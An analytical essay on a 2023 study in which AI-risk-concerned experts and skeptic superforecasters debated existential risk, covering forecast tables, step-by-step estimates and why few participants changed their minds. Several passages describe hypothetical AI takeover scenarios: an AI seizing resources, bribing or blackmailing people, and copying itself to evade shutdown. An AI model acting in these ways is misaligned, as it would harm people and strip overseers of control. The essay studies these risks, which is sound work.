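| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population by more than half | 5% | 1% |
| People use powerful AI widely, and well-being is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
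| The same, with well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| The same, with well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| The same, with well-being below 4, mainly because of misalignment, accidents or side effects | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI exists, but people don't use it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

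The groups disagreed most about one scenario, in which an AI pursues a plan that involves killing everyone. The concerned group's figures for extinction that AI causes intentionally are several hundred times as high as the skeptics', compared with about 17 times for extinction through deliberate misuse by people. If the concerned group simply thought humanity was more fragile, its figures should be higher by a similar factor on every path to extinction. The skeptics gave higher figures than the concerned group for the two outcomes in which people survive but live badly.

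The concerned group was also more hopeful, giving a 38% chance to a future with widespread AI and very high well-being, nearly three times the skeptics' figure. The skeptics gave more weight to futures in which life is about as good as it is now, or in which people build powerful AI and then hardly use it. They doubted that AI would change the world that much this century, for better or worse.

The groups' forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, 32% and 1%, help to separate two parts of the extinction scenario. Their final medians for existential catastrophe differ by a much larger factor:

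20 / 0.12 ≈ 167 ≈ 32 × 5.2

Suppose these medians were two people's forecasts, and every existential catastrophe began with a mass killing of this kind. The worried person would expect about 63% of such killings to end in existential catastrophe, and the skeptic would expect 12%. Their disagreement about whether enough people would survive would account for a factor of about 5 in the gap between their forecasts of existential catastrophe, and their disagreement about whether AI kills most people in the first place would account for a factor of 32.

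### Whether AI would want to, and whether it could

Skeptics mostly accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but they saw no strong reason to expect them. One skeptic, under the alias Gus, imagined a superintelligence that would just as readily do pure mathematics, and put the chance that a superintelligence would seek human extinction at 15%. Gus thought a few other skeptics would find even that too high. Others argued that a clever system would usually find an easier way to achieve its goals than violence, which is risky and takes a lot of resources, or that an AI trained on human data would absorb human values.

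Another skeptic, Blake, pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. This is a good reply to a scenario in which AI sets out to exterminate people as an end in itself, but a weaker one if AI takes the land and energy people need to live, because humans have wiped out other species that way without wishing them harm.

Most of the concerned group's arguments were of this second type. Xander argued that an AI expanding into space would need the Earth's resources most at the beginning, so leaving people in control of them would hinder it. Vincent imagined a system whose only goal was to add money to a bank account, which might keep people around while they were useful and stop providing for them later. Stella thought that training on human data might produce a system that imitates people without sharing their motives, which might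 therefore behave quite differently in an unfamiliar situation.

Stella also argued against relying on AI with limited goals. She said that sooner or later somebody will give a highly capable system an unlimited goal. A system that is safe only because of limits on what it can do probably couldn't, in her view, stop the system with the unlimited goal.

The groups disagreed about an AI's means of killing everyone as well as its motives. Several skeptics thought it would need much better robots first. Quentin, from the concerned group, replied that it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and could do a lot through computers alone.

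One crux question was whether leading superforecasters would say in 2030 that a technology capable of causing human extinction was at least 90% likely to exist by 2100. If they did, the median skeptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.75%, compared with 0.19% if they didn't. The concerned group's median would be 25% either way. This fits the two groups' arguments, since someone who expects a superintelligence to invent whatever weapon it needs will learn little from superforecasters' views on weapons.

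Thinking about a neglected scenario changed a few people's forecasts. The most worried participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, perhaps because the AI keeps them alive for the sake of trade with distant aliens. One skeptic raised theirs from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because of the danger of a period when AI systems are gaining control over people but are not yet clearly superior.

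### Putting a number on each step

A more direct way to find out where people disagree about a scenario is to divide it into steps and ask for a probability at each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2021. His scenario ends with people losing control to AI by 2070, and each of his estimates assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

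- it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands strategy (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build and use it (80%);
- it is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use (40%);
- some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage (65%);
- this continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%);
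- that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The estimates multiply to about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

One skeptic in the 2023 study had also answered Carlsmith's questions. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the skeptic as arriving at a probability about a hundredth of the one they had forecast for the study, which was 0.2% at the time. That is about 0.002%, or 1/2,500 of Carlsmith's figure.

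A gap that large can arise without a big disagreement at any one step. If each of the skeptic's six estimates were lower than Carlsmith's by the same factor, that factor would be only about 3.7, because 3.7 to the sixth power is roughly 2,500. The skeptic would say 11% where Carlsmith said 40%. Their disagreement about the scenario could therefore have no single crux.

The skeptic then lowered the forecast for the study, but only to 0.1%, about 50 times the probability the steps implied. The skeptic had been "hedging up", partly because 2100 is so far away and partly out of dislike for forecasting 0%. Most of the forecast evidently came from general caution rather than from Carlsmith's scenario.

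Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that disagreement about what AI will be like extends well beyond the 2023 study. The experts fell into two broad camps, which saw AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Many of the rest may never have considered the scenario that the concerned group fears most. The skeptics in the 2023 study had discussed that scenario for weeks, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their skepticism.

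### The same catastrophe later, or a different one

Six of the eleven outcomes in the 2023 survey are clearly bad: the three kinds of extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and the two futures with very low well-being. The institute also asked when in the next thousand years one of these might happen.

| When one of the six bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
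|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, so the groups look much closer over a thousand years than over this century. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director and one of the study's authors, says that both groups are worried about AI but strongly disagree about when it will become dangerous. His interviewer took this to mean that the skeptics weren't confident things would go well, and just expected them to take longer to go badly.

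The survey doesn't fully support that interpretation. Nearly all of the probability that skeptics gave to bad outcomes before 2100 was for outcomes short of extinction. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06%, and those for the other three bad outcomes add up to 7.5%. The survey's questions about later centuries didn't separate the six outcomes. A skeptic whose 30% reflects fear of a worldwide surveillance state in 2400 disagrees with someone whose 30% is for AI killing everyone by 2100.

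The answers to another question are stronger evidence of a disagreement about timing. The institute asked when AI would take over from humans as the main force shaping the future, with an advantage over humans at least as big as the one humans had over other animals in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the skeptic group, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think such a takeover would necessarily be bad.

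Since the skeptics expected AI to outdo human thinking in most fields by 2100, they had to explain the next 350 years. They thought some important tasks would still need people for a long time, as has happened with driving, and that machines would take longer to learn physical skills than mental ones. AI might also run out of useful training data. People might decide not to use it widely, or find that it cost too much.

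These delays would change how events unfold as well as when. A skeptic called James expected it to take a long time to build superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and longer still for it to kill everyone, which would give people many chances to intervene. In the concerned group's scenario, human-level AI quickly speeds up its own development, and most of those chances disappear. So even the 405-year gap between the medians is partly a disagreement about scenarios.

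### What explosive growth would mean

A question that appears to be about timing can also involve a disagreement over scenarios, as the question about growth shows. Participants forecast whether world output would rise by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43%, with forecasts from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2%, and their highest forecast, 11.2%, was below the concerned group's lowest.

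Participants also said how such growth would affect their forecast of existential catastrophe.

| Effect of growth above 15% | Concerned group | Skeptic group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lowers the risk | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No effect | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People who agreed about the overall danger disagreed about whether an economic boom would be good or bad news. Stella thought it would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI. Xander's estimate of the danger would fall from 35% to perhaps 25% if humanity had survived a year of such growth. Hank, a skeptic, thought the whole world might by then depend on the same AI technology and so be easier to disrupt.

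The group medians don't show this split. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would be 26% after such growth and about 20% without it. Growth therefore appears to raise the risk slightly, although six of the eleven thought it would lower the risk.

Two people can give identical forecasts and still react in opposite ways. In an invented example, Anna expects any AI catastrophe to come suddenly, before the economy has had time to boom, while Ben expects one only after a boom has made everyone dependent on AI.

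| Possible future | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No boom and no catastrophe | 50% | 70% |
| A boom and no catastrophe | 30% | 10% |
| A catastrophe without a boom | 20% | 0% |
| A boom, then a catastrophe | 0% | 20% |

Anna and Ben both give a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance of a boom. If the boom comes, Anna's forecast of catastrophe falls to zero and Ben's rises to 67%. If it doesn't, Anna's rises to 29% and Ben's falls to zero.

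The question was even harder to interpret because Rosenberg and colleagues don't count production by AI outside human control towards world output. A yes would therefore suggest that people were still in control when the growth happened, while a no could mean either that AI had fallen short of expectations or that it had escaped control before the growth could be recorded.

The question about explosive growth was the most informative one for the concerned group, and among the most likely to widen the disagreement between the two groups. People usually argue about whether explosive growth will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest spending more of that effort on what it would imply about the risk.

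### What each side treats as the default

Teshi called the skeptics' habit of multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction "default-success", and the concerned group's habit of multiplying the probabilities of the steps to survival "default-failure". In each case, the default outcome gets the remaining probability.

The choice between these methods depends partly on what people think advanced AI resembles. If AI is like earlier technologies, a catastrophe requires a long series of failures, and people can interrupt it at any point. If its arrival is more like that of humans among other large animals, the weaker species needs a lot of luck to survive. Wesley, from the concerned group, told Blake on a call that things could go many ways and that humans survived in very few of them.

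Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, which makes its sudden end seem unlikely, but it has never lived alongside anything more intelligent than itself.

Facts can still affect the choice of default. One concerned participant had based a forecast partly on what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. This person lowered the forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record was less bleak than they had thought.

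Disagreement about the value of theory was clearest in a question on alignment. Both groups gave a median probability of 5% that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the problem would agree on a solution that should work in principle. If that happened, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%.

The skeptics may have ignored this possibility because they distrust theory, as Rosenberg and colleagues believe. They may also have distrusted the judges, because a panel chosen by the concerned side was going to decide the answer. Many skeptics expected developers to solve alignment anyway, so a theoretical solution would only have confirmed what they already thought.

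These differences made the arguments frustrating for both sides. Skeptics who were asked for the flaw in a particular scenario often replied that the distant future is hard to predict. When skeptics asked exactly how AI would kill everyone, they often got a general argument about goals and intelligence.

### Whether questions about scenarios would have worked better

The study's main forecast combined AI takeover, accidents and misuse by people in one number. The institute could instead have asked participants to divide that number among several scenarios and then say how each event would change each part. This might have shown which scenario Xander and Zoe each had in mind when they expected opposite effects from the discovery that AI could evade shutdown. It would also have separated people like Anna from people like Ben. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for such "stories" within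 each group in future work, because members of the same group disagreed about which dangers were most likely.

With five scenarios, the 33 quick questions would have required 165 conditional forecasts from each person instead of 33. Participants had only about ten minutes for each question, and their quick answers were already unreliable. Skeptics who give a scenario a 0.02% chance would also struggle to judge whether an event should raise that to 0.03%.

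Some people's forecasts also don't come from particular scenarios. Teshi forecast around 60% but said this was not a strong claim about any specific chain of causes. Teshi expected people to lose control to much more capable AI, after which the planet's fate would depend on the AI's aims. Refuting one story about a virus or a robot army would barely affect that forecast. The skeptic who hedged upwards from 0.002% also had reason to ignore such stories, since most of that forecast didn't rest on one.

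Questions about scenarios would therefore probably have explained the disagreement better but done little to reduce it. They would have been most useful for a few events that people interpret in opposite ways, such as explosive growth. The institute could have asked the skeptics more about the bad outcomes they considered reasonably likely, including AI-enabled surveillance states and the death of half the population. Their forecasts for those outcomes were high enough that an event by 2030 could change them noticeably.

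## Why participants seldom changed their minds

In the 2023 study, six of the eleven people in the concerned group became less worried. The table shows the reasons they gave, as Rosenberg and colleagues reported them. The starting figure in the last row is based on the assumption that the same person gave the group's lowest forecast at both the start and the end.

| Start | End | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
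| 60% | 30% | Growing public and political attention to AI risk |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 21% | 18% | Further thought about how governments would regulate AI |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Other species had fared less badly after humans arose than this person had assumed |
| 65% | 55% | More weight on futures in which AI takes over but people survive |
| About 4% | 2.4% | None given |

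The first three people cited how governments and the public were responding to AI, and GPT-4 had just been released. The falls in the table total roughly 55 percentage points, and these three people account for 38 of them. Two of them were reacting to news they could have read without joining the study. The third had left regulation out of their original model, and the study may have prompted them to add it, because the organisers had asked everyone to spend about an hour on a question about AI policy.

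These reasons are surprising because the concerned group had not expected policy to matter much. In their quick answers, the median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if the US adopted at least four of twelve proposed policies and 22.9% if it didn't. After an hour's thought about a slightly stricter version, the figures were 18% and 27.8%. Yet someone who had mainly seen public attention grow lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, a much larger change than either of those differences.

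Perhaps participants had already allowed for most of the policies they expected, and the public alarm just came sooner than they had thought. But people may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. If so, the study's findings about cruxes deserve less trust, since they all depend on such predictions.

### How far a skeptic could expect to move

The skeptics had little room to move, partly because they started so low. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at p and is about to learn the answer to a question. The chance of a yes is c. The forecast will become a after a yes and b after a no. If the skeptic's numbers are consistent,

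p = ca + (1 − c)b

Subtracting p from both sides gives

c(a − p) + (1 − c)(b − p) = 0

The possible rises and falls in a forecast, weighted by their probabilities, therefore cancel out. A skeptic who expected eight weeks of discussion to leave them more worried on average should have raised their forecast before the discussion began.

This also limits the chance of a large rise. Let m be the skeptic's chance of ever reaching a forecast of 1%. Imagine that they write down their forecast when it first reaches 1%, or their last forecast if it never does. The number they write down must also average p. It will be at least 1% with probability m, and it can't be below zero otherwise, so

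p ≥ m × 1%

If p is 0.1%, m can be at most 10%, the limit Rosenberg and colleagues give. By the same reasoning, this skeptic can give at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

The concerned group could have expected much larger changes in their views. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can believe, without contradiction, that they have a 75% chance of ending up near zero and a 25% chance of becoming almost certain of disaster. So the arithmetic helps explain why the skeptics stayed where they were, but not why most of the concerned group stayed worried.

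It also limits only what a skeptic can expect, not how much their forecast should change after a surprise. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Several surprises of that size could raise it much further, although Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would react to more than one event at once. Someone who thinks 0.1% is far too low can reasonably expect the skeptic to be surprised.

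### Arguments without new evidence

Participants learned few new facts from the discussions, and most people on both sides had already heard the main arguments. Someone who has properly weighed an argument has no reason to change their forecast when they hear it again. The forecasters in the 2023 timelines dialogue later changed their forecasts, but they attributed this to events rather than to one another's arguments.

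Even the evidence participants expected to see by 2030 would do little to bring their views together. The most promising question was whether AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Blake, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. Learning the answer would bring their estimates only about one percentage point closer on average, closing roughly 5% of the gap.

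A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael's forecast would rise much more than Blake's, while a no would narrow it to about 19. On these numbers, several uneventful years would leave their forecasts closer together than a dramatic discovery would.

### What Aumann's theorem requires

Participants did learn that thoughtful people who had spent weeks on the question still disagreed with them. That was also evidence, since the other side might have noticed something the participants had missed.

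In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people can't go on disagreeing. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, they must have started from identical probabilities and must have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's view, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

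A small example shows why this works. A bag contains either two red balls and one blue or two blue and one red, and Maria and Tom think the two are equally likely. Each secretly draws a ball and puts it back. Maria draws red, so she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the bag is mostly red. Tom draws blue, so he thinks the chance is one-third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other drew. The two draws cancel out, so Maria and Tom both return to 50%.

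Now suppose that, before drawing, Maria was 90% sure that the bag was mostly red and Tom was only 10% sure. Once they have worked out each other's draws, they are back at 90% and 10%. Neither has misunderstood the other or made a mistake, and they could discuss the two draws for months without getting any closer to agreement.

The 2023 study looks more like this second case. Many skeptics treated survival as the default, while many in the concerned group treated extinction as the default, which works much like having different starting probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse* also calls the theorem's requirement of identical starting probabilities problematic for real disagreements.

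Participants also did not fully accept that the others were rational. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", and some people on each side thought the other side was wrong about the facts.

Of the conditions, participants came closest to meeting the one about knowing each other's views, because they discussed the reasoning behind their forecasts for weeks. But a forecast doesn't always reveal the evidence behind it. The skeptic who was "hedging up" gave a final number about 50 times what their own estimates for each step implied. Anyone working backwards from that number would have overestimated how seriously the skeptic took the scenario.

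The economist Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008, took a harsher view of lasting disagreement in their paper *Are Disagreements Honest?* They argued that people usually keep disagreeing because each assumes that they reason better than the other, though people object when someone else makes the same assumption. They concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, often because people deceive themselves.

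The participants in 2023 had better reasons than most to keep their views. Nine of the skeptics had records of accurate forecasting, and the concerned group knew more about AI. But each group also knew that the other deserved to be taken seriously. If they had given each other's views equal weight, the starting medians of 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics would have met at about 12.6% using a simple average, or about 1.8% using the geometric mean of the odds. The concerned group's median stayed well above 12.6%, and the skeptics' median stayed well below 1.8%.

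### Distrust, motive and reputation

People need not give equal weight to someone whose judgement they doubt. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups largely distrusted each other's analyses. When asked how they would respond if three of the five alignment researchers halved their forecasts, seven of the nine skeptics who answered said they would not change their own at all.

Gus, one of the skeptics, said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". If they couldn't convince Gus now, Gus saw no clear reason to follow them later, though that would depend on why they had changed their minds. So Gus was still open to a new argument, but not to an expert's opinion alone.

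People may also protect views they would like to keep. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this explanation for the lack of persuasion in the 2022 tournament. They find the result puzzling if participants were carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong.

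Karger and colleagues offer two findings in support. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Both findings could have innocent explanations. Yudkowsky's view, for example, implies a very high risk over the century but almost nothing about next year. People who mostly talk to worried colleagues will naturally overestimate how worried everyone else is. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters didn't change their minds.

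Fear of losing face in public was probably less important. In the 2021 conversations, any reader could see who had conceded what, but Rosenberg and colleagues used aliases in their report, so a skeptic could have moved to 5% without the public learning who it was. No skeptic did, although anyone who changed sides would still have had to face colleagues on the forum and on video calls. Publicity can also help people concede, as Barnett did after he and Besiroglu published precise terms for their bet.

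### What the two studies can and can't separate

The 2022 tournament and the 2023 study had different weaknesses but much the same result. Participants in the 2023 study were chosen because they disagreed, which could explain that study's result but not the tournament's. Thin discussion could explain the tournament's result but is a much less likely explanation for the 2023 one. So neither the choice of participants nor the quality of discussion seems to be the whole explanation, unless each study failed for a different reason.

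More time might have helped. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and that he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so there is also little evidence that it would have failed.

The median skeptic worked more than twice as long as the median concerned participant, but the two groups' medians moved by similar proportions, rising by a factor of 1.2 among the skeptics and falling by a factor of 1.25 among the concerned. If lack of time were the main obstacle, the skeptics should probably have moved further, though the groups differed in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

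Neither study can distinguish the effects of different starting assumptions from those of motivated reasoning. A participant could listen to every argument, repeat it accurately and still keep the same forecast for either reason.

The 2023 answers allow a better test because participants said in advance how they would react to particular events. Suppose evaluators conclude before 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. If a skeptic who promised to move to 1% in that case does so, they were probably reasoning honestly from a different starting point. If the skeptic stays at 0.1% and starts finding faults in the evaluation, motivated reasoning becomes more likely. Some of those faults might be real, so the institute would need to check which objections people had raised beforehand. Concerned participants would face the same test if the deadline passed and evaluators had found no such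 ability.

### How often scholars in other fields concede

Researchers in psychology and related fields have run adversarial collaborations on questions they can test with experiments. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who championed the method, hoped it would help make science more cumulative and collaborative. If participants in these collaborations usually changed their minds once the data came in, the stubbornness of participants in the AI risk discussions would look unusual.

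Participants in adversarial collaborations rarely give way completely. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark surveyed 29 scholars, about a third of whom reported that somebody's beliefs had changed. (Tetlock is also an author of the 2023 study.) These scholars said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their adversary had moved towards them. Five scholars complained that their adversary hadn't moved enough. No scholar said that the results favoured the other side more than their own, and the researchers know of no collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

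The evidence probably favoured the other side at least some of the time. Only 29 of the 87 people the researchers contacted replied, and scholars whose theories did badly may have been less willing to do so. Some who did reply may also have judged the results in their own favour.

An arbiter who had overseen several collaborations gave a kinder explanation. The arbiter had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but didn't think the results so far had justified it, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated beforehand.

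One scholar did report a definite change of mind, after discovering that a choice in their own team's analysis had partly caused it to conflict with an existing model. The closest parallel in the 2023 study is the participant who corrected an assumption about the fate of other species. Both people found a specific mistake in their own work and could correct it without accepting the other side's whole view.

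By a loose count, the AI participants changed their minds more often than these scholars. Not counting the person who corrected a typing error, 15 of the 22 ended with a different forecast. But a forecaster can record a small change, such as from 21% to 18%, while a scholar whose confidence in a theory fell that much would probably report no change.

The choice of test can also make it easier not to concede. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness. They needed experiments on which every theory made a prediction, and according to the paper, such compromises can produce tests of peripheral claims. Some theories also need extra assumptions to make a prediction about a given experiment. If the prediction fails, a theorist can give up the assumption and keep the theory.

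The 2023 study had a similar problem. Most of its crux questions had to be answerable by 2030, so they were often about events that had little to do with anyone's reasons for expecting extinction or survival. Participants could be wrong about several of them and still have good reason to keep their main forecast.

### Whether changed minds are the right measure

Some scholars in the survey rejected the idea that a collaboration should change anyone's mind. One called it "the wrong question to ask", arguing that science is about theory and evidence and has nothing to do with what scientists believe. The researchers who ran the survey also warn against looking for a winner, because many social science theories hold under some conditions and fail under others. On this view, a collaboration succeeds if both sides come away with a more accurate understanding of the problem and of each other.

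This defence is weaker for AI risk. Two psychologists can both be right about different conditions, but AI either will or won't cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Governments also have to decide what to do about AI while the disagreement continues, whereas psychologists can leave a dispute for the next generation to settle.

Mutual understanding between the two sides can still help newcomers decide. Karger notes that people in policy debates often assume a risk is large enough to matter without saying how large they think it is. Once both sides have given numbers and reasons, newcomers can say which parts they accept.

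The two sides may also agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. One skeptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

That works for precautions with small downsides but not for those with large ones. Suppose a long pause in AI development would halve the risk of existential catastrophe. Based on the final medians, the concerned group would expect the pause to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, and the skeptics would expect a reduction of 0.06 points. A skeptic could reasonably support safety tests and still reject the pause, however well they understood the case for it. Whether people change their forecasts matters a great deal for decisions like that one.

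Participants can also claim to understand the other side more easily than they can claim a changed forecast, especially when the organisers judge understanding by comparing short summaries. The organisers could test it more strictly by asking each side to predict the other's forecasts and scoring the answers. The strongest believers in AI risk would have done badly on such a test in 2022, since they overestimated how worried other people were.
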